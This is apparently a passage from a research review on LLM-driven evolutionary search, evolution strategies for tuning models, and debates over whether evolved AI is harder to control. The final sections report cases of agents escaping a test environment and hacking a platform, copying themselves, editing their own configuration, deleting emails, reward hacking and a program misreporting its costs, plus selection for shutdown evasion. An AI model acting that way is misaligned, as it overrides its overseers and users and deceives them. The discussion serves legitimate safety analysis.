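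Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, also found that evolution did better than independent sampling. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services, and ran each method ten times with 64 programs per run. On a scale where a simple fixed rule scores 0 percent and a controller that always knows the true state of the radio channels scores 100 percent, independent sampling averaged 16.3 percent and evolution 32.1 percent. Both methods produced the same number of programs, but evolution probably used more tokens. However, independent sampling improved little after its first few attempts, so extra tokens might not have closed the gap.

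### Many short runs or a few long ones

A search limited to 8,000 programs can use them in one long run or split them into forty runs of 200. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this choice matters by running each of the same three evolutionary methods forty times on each of the five tasks.

The rankings changed with the number of runs. On the Heilbronn problem, a method called AdaEvolve was best on average if researchers made only one run, but another, EvoX, was best if they made forty and kept the top result. On the data-transfer task, EvoX rose from last to first. Part of that rise may not be real, because the later audit found that the top EvoX program on this task had reported its own costs incorrectly.

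The best split also differed between methods. On a task about managing language-model servers, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 programs each and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Comparing methods on a single run at a single length, as is common, can therefore give the wrong winner. ShinkaEvolve might also have done better in the nine-problem comparison with several shorter runs for the same money.

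### One lineage or a population

Hill climbing keeps inheritance and selection but drops the population. The evidence that inheritance matters is strong, at least when a task has many parts to learn. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) used a language model to improve prompts and short programs by showing it four mistakes at a time. The model always revised the original version in half of the conditions and the best version so far in the other half, with the same number of evaluations in both.

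Revising the best prompt so far, instead of starting from the original each time, raised accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points across seven tasks. On one task, the prompt had to produce customer-service replies that followed company policies the model had not been told. Accuracy on that task was 29 percent when each revision started from the original and 98 percent when revisions accumulated. When revisions accumulated, the model was no longer shown mistakes that earlier revisions had fixed, and was shown new ones instead. When it started from the original each time, even a summary of all the mistakes did not make up the difference.

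Inheritance made almost no difference on two tasks that the model could already do well. Yang and Shi also built most of their tasks around hidden rules, and they acknowledge that this favours methods that accumulate such rules. So their result is compatible with the small advantages that Oved and colleagues found on tasks where one good attempt achieves most of the possible improvement.

The case for keeping a population as well is much weaker. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, started with hill climbing and added other components step by step, including archives, MAP-Elites and separate populations. They tested 30 versions on three mathematical problems with four models, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. After correcting for the number of versions tested, they found none that was reliably better than hill climbing.

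The most promising version used a random earlier program as the parent 20 percent of the time and the best program otherwise. The full OpenEvolve versions ranked lowest. Gupta and colleagues matched the number of outputs, which if anything favoured OpenEvolve because its prompts are longer.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, got similar results with larger batches. In each round, the model wrote up to 512 edits of the best program so far. On circle packing, this clearly beat repeatedly editing the original program. It also produced the best published packing, in under five hours on eight processors, using a model with 20 billion weights. On the Erdős problem, they tried keeping several good programs, adding dissimilar ones and evolving separate groups. None of these changes significantly improved on hill climbing, and most made the results worse, though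 with three runs per method they could have missed a small benefit.

These results are evidence against the idea that language-model search needs an archive of stepping stones. They don't refute Lehman and Stanley's argument. Hill climbing should get stuck in a deceptive maze, but circle packing and similar problems may not be very deceptive. A language model may also need fewer stepping stones because it can make several useful changes in one edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tests don't settle whether an archive is needed, because they did not include hill climbing.

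### The ceiling that people set

In the nine-problem comparison, all the methods reached the same result on the uncertainty inequality. This problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Both may be negative near zero, and the aim is to make both stop being negative as close to zero as possible. Programs built the function from a few standard curves, choosing how much of each to add.

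Search improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem by hand to allow twice as many curves, and rescaled the curves to avoid numerical errors. On the same 20-dollar budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound roughly twenty times as much as search had under the old one.

Conversely, restricting the search space made the results of all three methods worse. With no circle allowed a radius above 0.1, all three reached 2.514 on circle packing, well below their usual 2.63. With the functions in the Erdős problem limited to ten steps, all three again stopped at the same value as each other, which was worse than without the limit.

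Starting programs can limit scores less visibly. On the problem about sums and differences of sets, every method that Beck and colleagues tried stopped at about 95 percent of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program searched only among integers below 250, while the best known sets extend to much larger numbers. A run that used a different model, no starting program and a hint about the larger numbers reached 99 percent. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari found that starting from a hand-written expert rule, which scored 58.9 percent alone, raised evolution's score from 32.1 to 64.9 percent. That gain was larger than evolution's earlier gain over independent sampling.

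A good starting program can also make a search look more productive than it was. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reported ten new records for packing 101 to 114 circles, from a search that cost 28 dollars. But the starting program had beaten all ten old records before the language model changed anything. The search then raised the total score across all twelve targets by about 1 percent, and nearly all of that gain came from the first five dollars of spending.

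The instructions given to the model also matter. On a task about classifying bank customers' questions, GEPA, an evolutionary method for improving prompts, scored 66 percent, while Yang and Shi's hill climbing scored 37. Yang and Shi noticed that GEPA's instructions to its model included copying useful facts into the new prompt. Adding one sentence with that instruction raised hill climbing's score to 86 percent, using less than half as many tokens as GEPA.

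This resembles the stall in the artificial worlds. POET kept producing new obstacle courses for longer when its designers enlarged the space of possible courses, much as the new formulation helped every method at once. Gideoni and colleagues call today's systems a "confined form of open-endedness" because people still set the most important parts of a problem, such as the search space and the evaluator. This supports the view that artificial worlds lacked a rich enough medium more than it supports the view that mutation was the main limit.

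### Population search in recent mathematics

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, offers a comparison on open mathematical problems. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version in which several provers work separately, each revising its own proof in response to error messages. The full version evolves a shared population of unfinished proofs, according to *OEIS Open* (2026).

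Gideoni and colleagues cite the basic version's competitive results as evidence that their findings extend to budgets of hundreds of dollars. *h1* (2026) compares another prover with both versions on six problems posed by Paul Erdős, and all three systems solved at least five. A shared population was therefore not needed to solve five of the problems, though it may have affected the cost.

Evolution can also fail to improve a proof at all. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) reports a run in which ShinkaEvolve used Claude Opus 4.7 to try to improve a proved bound. After 100 generations, 88 of 103 programs had reproduced the starting bound and the rest had failed. The model had made cosmetic edits and had not tried to change the structure of the proof. This was a single run with no matched comparison, so it shows only that the loop does not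 guarantee progress.

Other successes came from general-purpose models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) attributes OpenAI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a general reasoning model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits a general-purpose system with solving a prominent open problem in 2026. Neither description mentions a population, but a developer could have used one without saying so. The developers behind the largest mathematical results of autumn 2026 do not appear to have published how their models searched, so those results are not yet evidence for or against evolution.

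### An experiment that would settle it

The decisive experiment would run all four methods with the same model, prompts and starting programs on a few dozen problems chosen in advance. Some should be deceptive, so that a search has to pass through worse solutions to reach good ones. Others should be related, because Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve most effective across many loosely related problems, and most comparisons so far treat each problem separately. Each method would get the same total budget for tokens and evaluation, and the experiment would test budgets from 20 dollars to several thousand, with perhaps forty repetitions. The researchers would use separate practice problems to choose how each method divides its budget between long and short runs, and would check every winning program with a stricter evaluator.

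If hill climbing kept improving at large budgets after both kinds of sampling had levelled off, the extra gains would be due to selection by score. If population search then kept improving after hill climbing had stopped, those further gains would be due to the archive.

A second round would let every method rewrite the formulation of the problem as well as the program, while a fixed checker tested each answer against the original mathematical question. On the uncertainty inequality, for instance, a method could choose to add more curves, but its function would still have to meet the original conditions. If only population search found better formulations, evolution would be helping to raise the limit that people's choice of formulation now places on the results. If no method found any, a larger budget would only bring each search closer to that limit.

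## Can evolution compete with gradient training on cost?

Every search in the previous section started from a language model already trained with gradients. Natural evolution had no such start and still produced human intelligence, so a large enough evolutionary search should be able to do the same in a computer. Clune uses this argument to defend AI-generating algorithms. The argument doesn't show how large the search would have to be, which depends on how much computation evolution used and how lucky it was.

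### How lucky evolution was

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that the argument assumes evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it evolved. Because of this observation selection effect, our existence may be no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve.

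Philosophers disagree about whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Suppose a million planets have life. One theory implies that intelligence evolves on all of them, and another that it evolves on just one. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all observers. Both theories imply that every observer lives where intelligence evolved, so learning that you do favours neither. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for theories that imply more observers. It multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by a million before you consider any other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom accept that such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable.

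Even under the self-sampling assumption, some facts about Earth are informative, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, in our own line of descent. Octopuses, crows and elephants all use tools. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Learning, memory and tool use therefore evolved separately several times, so they were probably not extremely hard to evolve. But all these animals inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor, and the origin of that nervous system could still have been a fluke. The later evolution of human-level intelligence could also have been a fluke, since no other animals have reached it.

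The timing of human evolution is further evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve, an argument Shulman and Bostrom take from the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose intelligence required n hard steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all n steps happen, the chance that they finish within a fraction f of the habitable period is fⁿ. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, with roughly 1.1 billion years left. The chance of finishing that early is 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, with seven hard steps, but about one in 70,000 with fifty. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and the model implies that at most one of them came after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, though it puts no limit on how hard each step was.

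The selection effect therefore weakens the argument most when applied to the early stages of evolution, such as the origin of life and of nerve cells. Engineers can skip some of those stages, since a computer runs on electricity and doesn't need to evolve a metabolism.

### How much computation evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. They assumed that about 10²⁵ neurons were alive at any time over a billion years. To finish the simulation in one year, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ arithmetic operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron was. The fastest supercomputer at the time of their estimate could perform 10¹⁶ per second.

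Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate as one of several reference points for the cost of training an AI system that could transform the economy. She multiplied three rough guesses:

- The time since the first neurons, about 600 million years, is on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds.
- About 10²¹ animals were alive at any given time, and the average one was about as simple as a nematode worm.
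- Each performed the equivalent of about 10⁴ operations per second.

The product is 10⁴¹ operations. Tiny animals contribute heavily to this total because there are so many of them. By Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes perform about as many operations per second as all living human brains combined.

AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had the largest training run of 2019. It took about 10²³ operations, fewer than evolution performed in one second. Even if the largest training runs of 2026 reach 10²⁷ operations, evolution's total would still be 100 trillion times larger.

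Cotra's evolution figure of 10⁴¹ was an attempt at an upper limit. She gave about a 90 percent chance that this much computation or less would be enough with the algorithms of 2020, and her main estimates, which extrapolated from existing neural networks, had medians between 10³¹ and 10³⁸. Her overall forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with anticipating the current AI boom but considers that date no longer plausible. The evolution figure is now mainly of historical interest. It may also be too low for an upper limit, because it assumes that one planet is enough. If intelligence normally takes a million planets' worth of attempts, repeating evolution would take a million times as much computation.

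### Whether engineers would repeat it

These figures matter only if someone would build AI this way, and Byrnes (2021) argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that nobody will. He describes natural selection as an outer algorithm that searches, and the human brain as running the inner algorithm that it found. If engineers copied evolution, the search would produce a learning algorithm that they did not understand. Byrnes expects them to write the learning algorithm themselves, as they always have, and to use automated search only to adjust its settings.

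His most practical reason is time, because a system that has to learn about the world from scratch might need weeks or months for each trial. An outer loop would then receive far too few scores to design a learning algorithm, and engineers would rather find out why a trial had failed than wait for the next mutation. He also expects an algorithm found this way to run slowly. For example, a network that mostly multiplies matrices could learn to sort a list, but it would sort far less efficiently than ordinary sorting code. These objections apply to any search that designs a learner from nothing, including one that uses gradients.

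One reply is that a designer could avoid much of natural evolution's wasted effort. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of its selection went into things like contests between parasites and immune systems, and that it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. It also favoured intelligence only when the benefits outweighed drawbacks such as higher energy use. A designer could select for intelligence alone, using a graded series of tests in a much simpler world. Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate the saving, and thought it might be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. Cutting Cotra's figure to 10²⁷ would take a factor of 10¹⁴, so the saving could be more than enough or far too small.

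It also partly supports Byrnes's point. Each saving comes from something the designer understands and supplies, and with enough of these, the search resembles engineering more than natural evolution. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine already fit this description, since they modify readable code and rely on language models that people trained. Their trials take minutes or hours, so they also avoid the problem he raises about slow trials.

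### Evolving the weights directly

Selection can also act on a network's weights, as it did when POET trained its walkers with evolution strategies. In each round, the program scores N copies of the network, each with different random noise in its weights, and moves the original toward the noise that scored well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, use this update:

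θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ, summed from n = 1 to N

Here θ is the list of weights, α sets the step size, and εₙ is the noise for copy n, with one random number for each weight. Copy n has the weights θ + σεₙ, where σ sets the strength of the noise. Zₙ is copy n's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose there are four copies of a network with only two weights. To keep the arithmetic simple, every noise value is +1 or −1, although real ones come from a bell curve.

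| Copy | Noise on first weight | Noise on second weight | Score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 21 | 0.2 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 27 | 1.4 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 13 | −1.4 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 19 | −0.2 |

The average score is 20 and the standard deviation is 5. For the first weight, the average of Z times the noise is (0.2 + 1.4 + 1.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.8. For the second, it is (0.2 − 1.4 − 1.4 + 0.2)/4 = −0.6. If α is 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.08 and the second falls by 0.06. This is the direction a gradient would give, but the program only had to run the copies and compare their scores.

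With just copies A and B, the first weight would not have moved at all, because both copies had the same noise there, even though that weight affects the score more. A large network has this problem on a huge scale, since it has far more weights than copies. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give a formula for the resulting error, which assumes that the score changes in proportion to small changes in the weights:

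expected squared error = ((d + 1)/N) × (length of the true gradient)²

Here d is the number of weights, and N is the number of random directions, each tried both forwards and backwards. With a billion weights and 30 directions, the error is typically about 5,800 times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient would take about a billion directions. By this calculation, tuning a large language model with evolution strategies looks hopeless.

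### Thirty copies and billions of weights

Qiu and colleagues tried it anyway in September 2025, with 30 copies per round and models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights. The main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. (One answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.)

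They compared evolution strategies with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and gradient training makes the rewarded ones more likely. GRPO judges each answer against a group of other answers to the same question. Every method used the same number of training examples. For five of the seven models, the table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with GRPO using groups of 30 answers.

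| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

On the Countdown puzzle, evolution strategies did best on all seven models, with an average gain of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. The researchers tuned PPO and GRPO for each model but used the same settings for every evolutionary run, so the comparison was not obviously unfair to reinforcement learning. But Countdown is a narrow puzzle, and the results may not carry over to other tasks.

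Qiu and colleagues suggest that so few copies might be enough because only a small number of directions in a pretrained model matter for a given task. If 100 directions mattered, the noise formula for those alone would give a squared error of 101/30, or about 3.4, times the squared length of the gradient, and most of that error would average out over a few hundred rounds. They also point out that reinforcement learning adds randomness at every token, which makes it hard to tell which choices earned the reward. In their method, each copy always gives the same answer to a question, so differences in score come only from the weights. They acknowledge they have no direct evidence yet for their explanation.

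If few directions matter, most of each update is noise in directions that don't affect the task. Some of those directions might matter for other tasks, so the model could lose abilities that nobody was scoring. Qiu and colleagues found some indirect evidence against this in a second experiment, where they rewarded a model for short answers. At similar rewards, GRPO moved the model's outputs about twice as far from the original model's as evolution strategies did. They saw reward hacking only with GRPO. Low divergence suggests that a model has forgotten little, but they measured it on prompts for the same task, which is a poor test of unrelated skills.

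### EGGROLL and its successor

Large populations were still slow, because each copy needed its own random number for every weight. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that can build the noise for a matrix of weights by multiplying two random vectors. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights but with this method needs only 8,192 random numbers. All the copies share the main calculation, and each adds a small correction. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models with large populations, reaching up to 91 percent of the speed of simply running the model. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the simpler noise increases the expected squared error by only 0.098 percent.

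Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO on Countdown, using an RWKV-7 model with 1.5 billion weights. With the same hardware and time, EGGROLL scored 35 percent and GRPO 23 percent. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, against 64 for GRPO. The comparison favours EGGROLL partly because RWKV is a recurrent network, a design that needs little memory for each answer. On Qwen models, which are transformers, the more common design, the two methods performed about equally. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 7 to 33 percent in 12 hours on 32 processors. GRPO would have needed too much memory to run in that setting.

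In September 2026, Kaya and Hashemi improved on EGGROLL with a version called LOO-ROLL. EGGROLL tries each random direction both forwards and backwards, while LOO-ROLL tries it once and compares the score with the other copies' average score. The same number of trials covers twice as many directions. In 14 tests with models of up to 14 billion weights, LOO-ROLL was significantly better in 11 and significantly worse in none, given equal time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 14.1 percentage points higher than EGGROLL with an 8-billion-weight model and 7.9 points higher with a 14-billion-weight one.

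By late 2026, evolution strategies could compete with reinforcement learning for refining models of moderate size on tasks with a clear score, though none of these experiments used a model near the size of the largest commercial ones. The method may also be less different from gradient training than it seems. Sarkar and colleagues proved that as networks grow, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient, provided the noise shrinks fast enough. In that limit, evolution strategies give a noisy estimate of the slope that gradient training follows. Qiu and colleagues think their runs found different kinds of solutions from GRPO's, and the theorem does not rule this out because it describes only the limit.

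The method does have practical advantages. It works with scores and networks that have no usable gradient, and machines that share the work only have to exchange scores. Skipping the gradient calculation also saves memory.

### Starting from random weights

The argument from natural evolution is about creating a model from scratch, which is much harder than refining a pretrained one. Sarkar and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training a six-layer language model from random weights to predict text one character at a time. They used 8-bit integer weights, which are awkward for gradient training, and varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 while keeping the amount of text in each round the same.

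The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a gradient-trained transformer of the same depth and width, but the population used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The networks also had different designs, and the transformer was trained with a basic form of gradient descent, so the lower error is not good evidence that evolution learns better from the same text. Sarkar and colleagues present the method as a way to use extra computing power when data is scarce.

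Thirty copies were enough for Countdown, but here a population of two did far worse than the larger ones, and the researchers consider large populations critical for pretraining. This difference makes sense if few directions matter when a model can already do most of what a task requires, but many matter when it is untrained. Predicting text also suits gradient training especially well, because every token provides an error to learn from, while each copy in an evolutionary round returns a single score.

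If the factor of 180 applied to a training run that normally costs $100 million, the evolutionary version would cost $18 billion. The noise formula suggests that the factor would be higher for a larger network.

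## Is evolutionary search harder to control by its nature?

Evolving a large model from scratch takes a lot of compute, but evolutionary search can already refine existing models and write the code around them. Some researchers think it also carries risks that ordinary training doesn't. They argue that people may be unable to steer a search designed to surprise them, and that selection may favour systems that escape human control.

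### Indirect control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, trace the problem to how indirectly the designer of an open-ended search influences its products. They separate three things:

- The ideal objective is what the designer really wants, including that nobody gets hurt.
- The explicit incentives are what the search actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn for themselves.

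In ordinary training, the developer's goal and the explicit incentive are usually close. A developer who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is only a guess about which conditions might produce something good. Natural evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was a by-product. Human desires then diverged from what evolution rewarded, which is why people use birth control.

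Ecoffet and colleagues think this divergence can be good. They argue that much of what people value, including love and justice, exists because humans stopped serving evolution's incentive. A designer might therefore want evolved agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them, whereas most safety research tries to tie an AI system to goals that people chose. But agents that outgrow their incentives could also end up with worse ones.

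Breeding has had mixed results. People turned wolves into friendly dogs, and bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant for. The dog and fox breeders chose which animals reproduced, while nobody controlled the toads' reproduction after their release.

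Gradient training can also give agents unintended goals, if those goals happen to earn the same reward as the intended one. Open-ended search differs in having a wider gap between what the designer wants and the explicit incentives. This gap is wide in Tierra and much narrower in AlphaEvolve, where the user scores programs on the problem to be solved, so the concern applies to some evolutionary searches much more than to others.

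### From novelty to unpredictability

Sheth and colleagues, in a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, start from the definition of open-endedness, with its conditions of novelty and learnability. Their argument has four steps:

1. By the novelty condition, an observer who stops learning will always find some later artifacts harder to predict.
2. A worse prediction means that the observer gave the artifact a lower probability.
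3. People therefore cannot foresee everything the system will produce, and some of it may be dangerous, such as a discovery that helps someone make a biological weapon.
4. Artifacts that pass a safety check today may be unlike later ones, so the check expires.

The first step is true by definition, but no existing system is known to be open-ended without limit. Sheth and colleagues reply that partly adaptive systems have the same problems in a weaker form. They cite reports about OpenClaw, a software agent. In one, it began deleting a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. That was a memory failure and did not involve novelty or selection. In another, it scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people did not notice the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The second case is closer to what they fear, although it involved no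 population of competing agents.

The second step holds for a single prediction but not always for averages. Suppose an observer always gives one artifact a probability of 0.5, and gives another 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half. With the usual logarithmic measure of error, the second artifact has a larger average error (1.24 bits against 1) but also a higher average probability (0.55 against 0.5). This is a minor flaw, because growing error is also a form of unpredictability.

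The third step needs another premise, because unpredictable artifacts aren't necessarily harmful. A program could keep inventing surprising Go strategies without hurting anyone. For novelty to be dangerous, the search must be able to reach harmful artifacts, and someone or something must be able to use them. Both conditions are plausible for a coding agent with internet access, but not for a search that packs circles into a square.

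The learnability condition weakens the fourth step. Someone who keeps watching will predict any given artifact better than someone who stopped earlier, so repeating the check should help. But the condition doesn't guarantee that the observer will keep up. Here are two invented formulas for the error in predicting artifact T after watching until time t:

L(t, T) = T − t

L(t, T) = T + 1/t

Both satisfy novelty and learnability. With the first, an observer who has seen everything up to the previous artifact always has an error of 1. With the second, the same observer's error is about 10 for the tenth artifact and 100 for the hundredth, so the observer keeps learning but falls further behind. The definition allows either outcome, so experiments would have to show whether human overseers could keep up with a real system.

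Sheth and colleagues also express the expiry of safety checks as a formula. R_t(A) is the harm that an observer at time t expects from artifact A, and ε is the highest acceptable risk. A certificate fails if there are times t < t′ < t* such that

R_t(A at t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A at t*) > ε

The same observer makes both estimates at the same time, so the formula, read literally, describes someone who already expects the later artifact to be too risky. That person could limit the approval to the earlier artifact. The formula does not cover a greater danger, which is that the observer expects little harm and is wrong.

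They use a similar formula for alignment, meaning how well a system's behaviour fits human values. They acknowledge that the definition of open-endedness doesn't imply that a system will become misaligned, because neither of its conditions, novelty and learnability, involves values.

A safety test may not apply to later versions of a changing system. The same is true of gradient training, where developers have to test a model again after retraining it. Sheth and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning differs because a fixed reward gives some basis for predicting behaviour. But AlphaEvolve also has a fixed score, and knowing that a score will rise isn't enough to predict how the system will raise it. Whether a system keeps changing after its release matters more in practice. An agent that rewrites itself during use keeps changing, whereas a program found by AlphaEvolve stays the same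 once the search ends.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels gave a different reason for concern in *PNAS*. They distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra is a small, sealed ecosystem of very simple programs, and it still produced parasites and cheats.

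A danger of this kind would not require human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate mammals. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots with animal-level intelligence could do serious harm, especially in large cooperating groups.

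The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had already argued that market competition makes natural selection a force in AI development. In *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) argues that future AI agents will have selfish tendencies because natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. For instance, self-preservation and deception could help an agent's information spread. But this argument applies to any AI systems that compete to be used and copied, including those made by gradient training.

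Müller and colleagues think even breeding AI systems could go wrong. Farmers selected animals and plants for traits that didn't make their reproduction harder to control, such as the taste of milk, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive people or escape.

They also warn that imperfect control selects for escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose ten of 1,000 variants of an agent can avoid being shut down. A shutdown order removes the other 990, and if the ten survivors can copy themselves, the next population will consist of evaders. If people still control copying, the survivors are a security failure, but they don't start a new population. Gradient training can have a similar effect without copying, because training a model against an imperfect detector rewards whatever the detector misses.

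### The domestication reply

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, because systems vary, some succeed more than others, and successful features get copied. But they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that AI development is less so because developers plan ahead, borrow ideas from unrelated systems and sometimes redesign everything at once. Developers can also select for obedience, as dog breeders do, so competition need not produce selfish systems.

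They argue that domestication depends on who controls reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* notes that house cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates.

In a *PNAS* commentary and a longer essay, Boudry applied the argument to the 2026 paper, which had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he replies, correctly for the present system, that humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

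His comparison with chess is weaker. Developers have selected chess computers for greater ability for decades, and they are no harder to control. But skill at chess doesn't help a program copy itself or avoid being switched off, while skill at finding weaknesses in computer networks might.

Boudry's stronger point is that ability does not create a motive. He thinks a drive for self-preservation or dominance would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a system could evade a restriction just because the restriction blocked its assigned task. A reader's comment on Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* mentions an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That behaviour did not come from a long history of blind selection.

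The two sides also disagree about AI models that anyone can copy and modify. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that selection by many users and competitors resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders shaped medieval crops and dogs, and that differing preferences among breeders make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. This is a good reason not to call such selection blind. But even if one breeder selects obedient agents, another can still select agents that evade security filters, and a regulator would have to control both.

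### Judging by outward behaviour

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people will have to judge complex evolving systems by their outward behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responds that breeders worked this way for millennia, selecting dogs without knowing anything about genes.

The difference in scale weakens the comparison with dogs. Suppose a system fails badly once in every million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem. If copies of the system perform ten million tasks a day, they will fail badly about ten times a day. One dog's rare outburst harms far fewer people. But the arithmetic is the same for a system made by gradient training, so it supports caution with any widely used opaque AI.

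Müller and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request or by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this ability has not yet come from evolution. Their evidence therefore suggests that ordinary training could produce the first step toward an ecosystem, and that natural selection could drive what happens afterwards.

Boudry agrees that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be dangerous and hard to eradicate. He expects a continuing contest, like the one between computer viruses and security software, with no final victory for either side. Some biological evidence supports him. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that return to the wild, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive there, though many have done so. The biological record may be a poor guide to how fast AI systems could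 evolve, because they could inherit acquired traits and improve their own designs without waiting for lucky mutations, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out.

The remaining disagreement is partly about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that restrictions also cause harm, and cites deaths from air pollution where countries rejected nuclear power. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree more about how close current methods are to needing such a ban.

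### When selection changes more than the chosen trait

The domestication reply assumes that breeders can select for the traits they want. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail. Its populations each had 20 agents, which all used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

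Every round, the agents tried to solve a problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost 1. An agent that kept using the initial average of about 310 tokens would lose about 210 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth.

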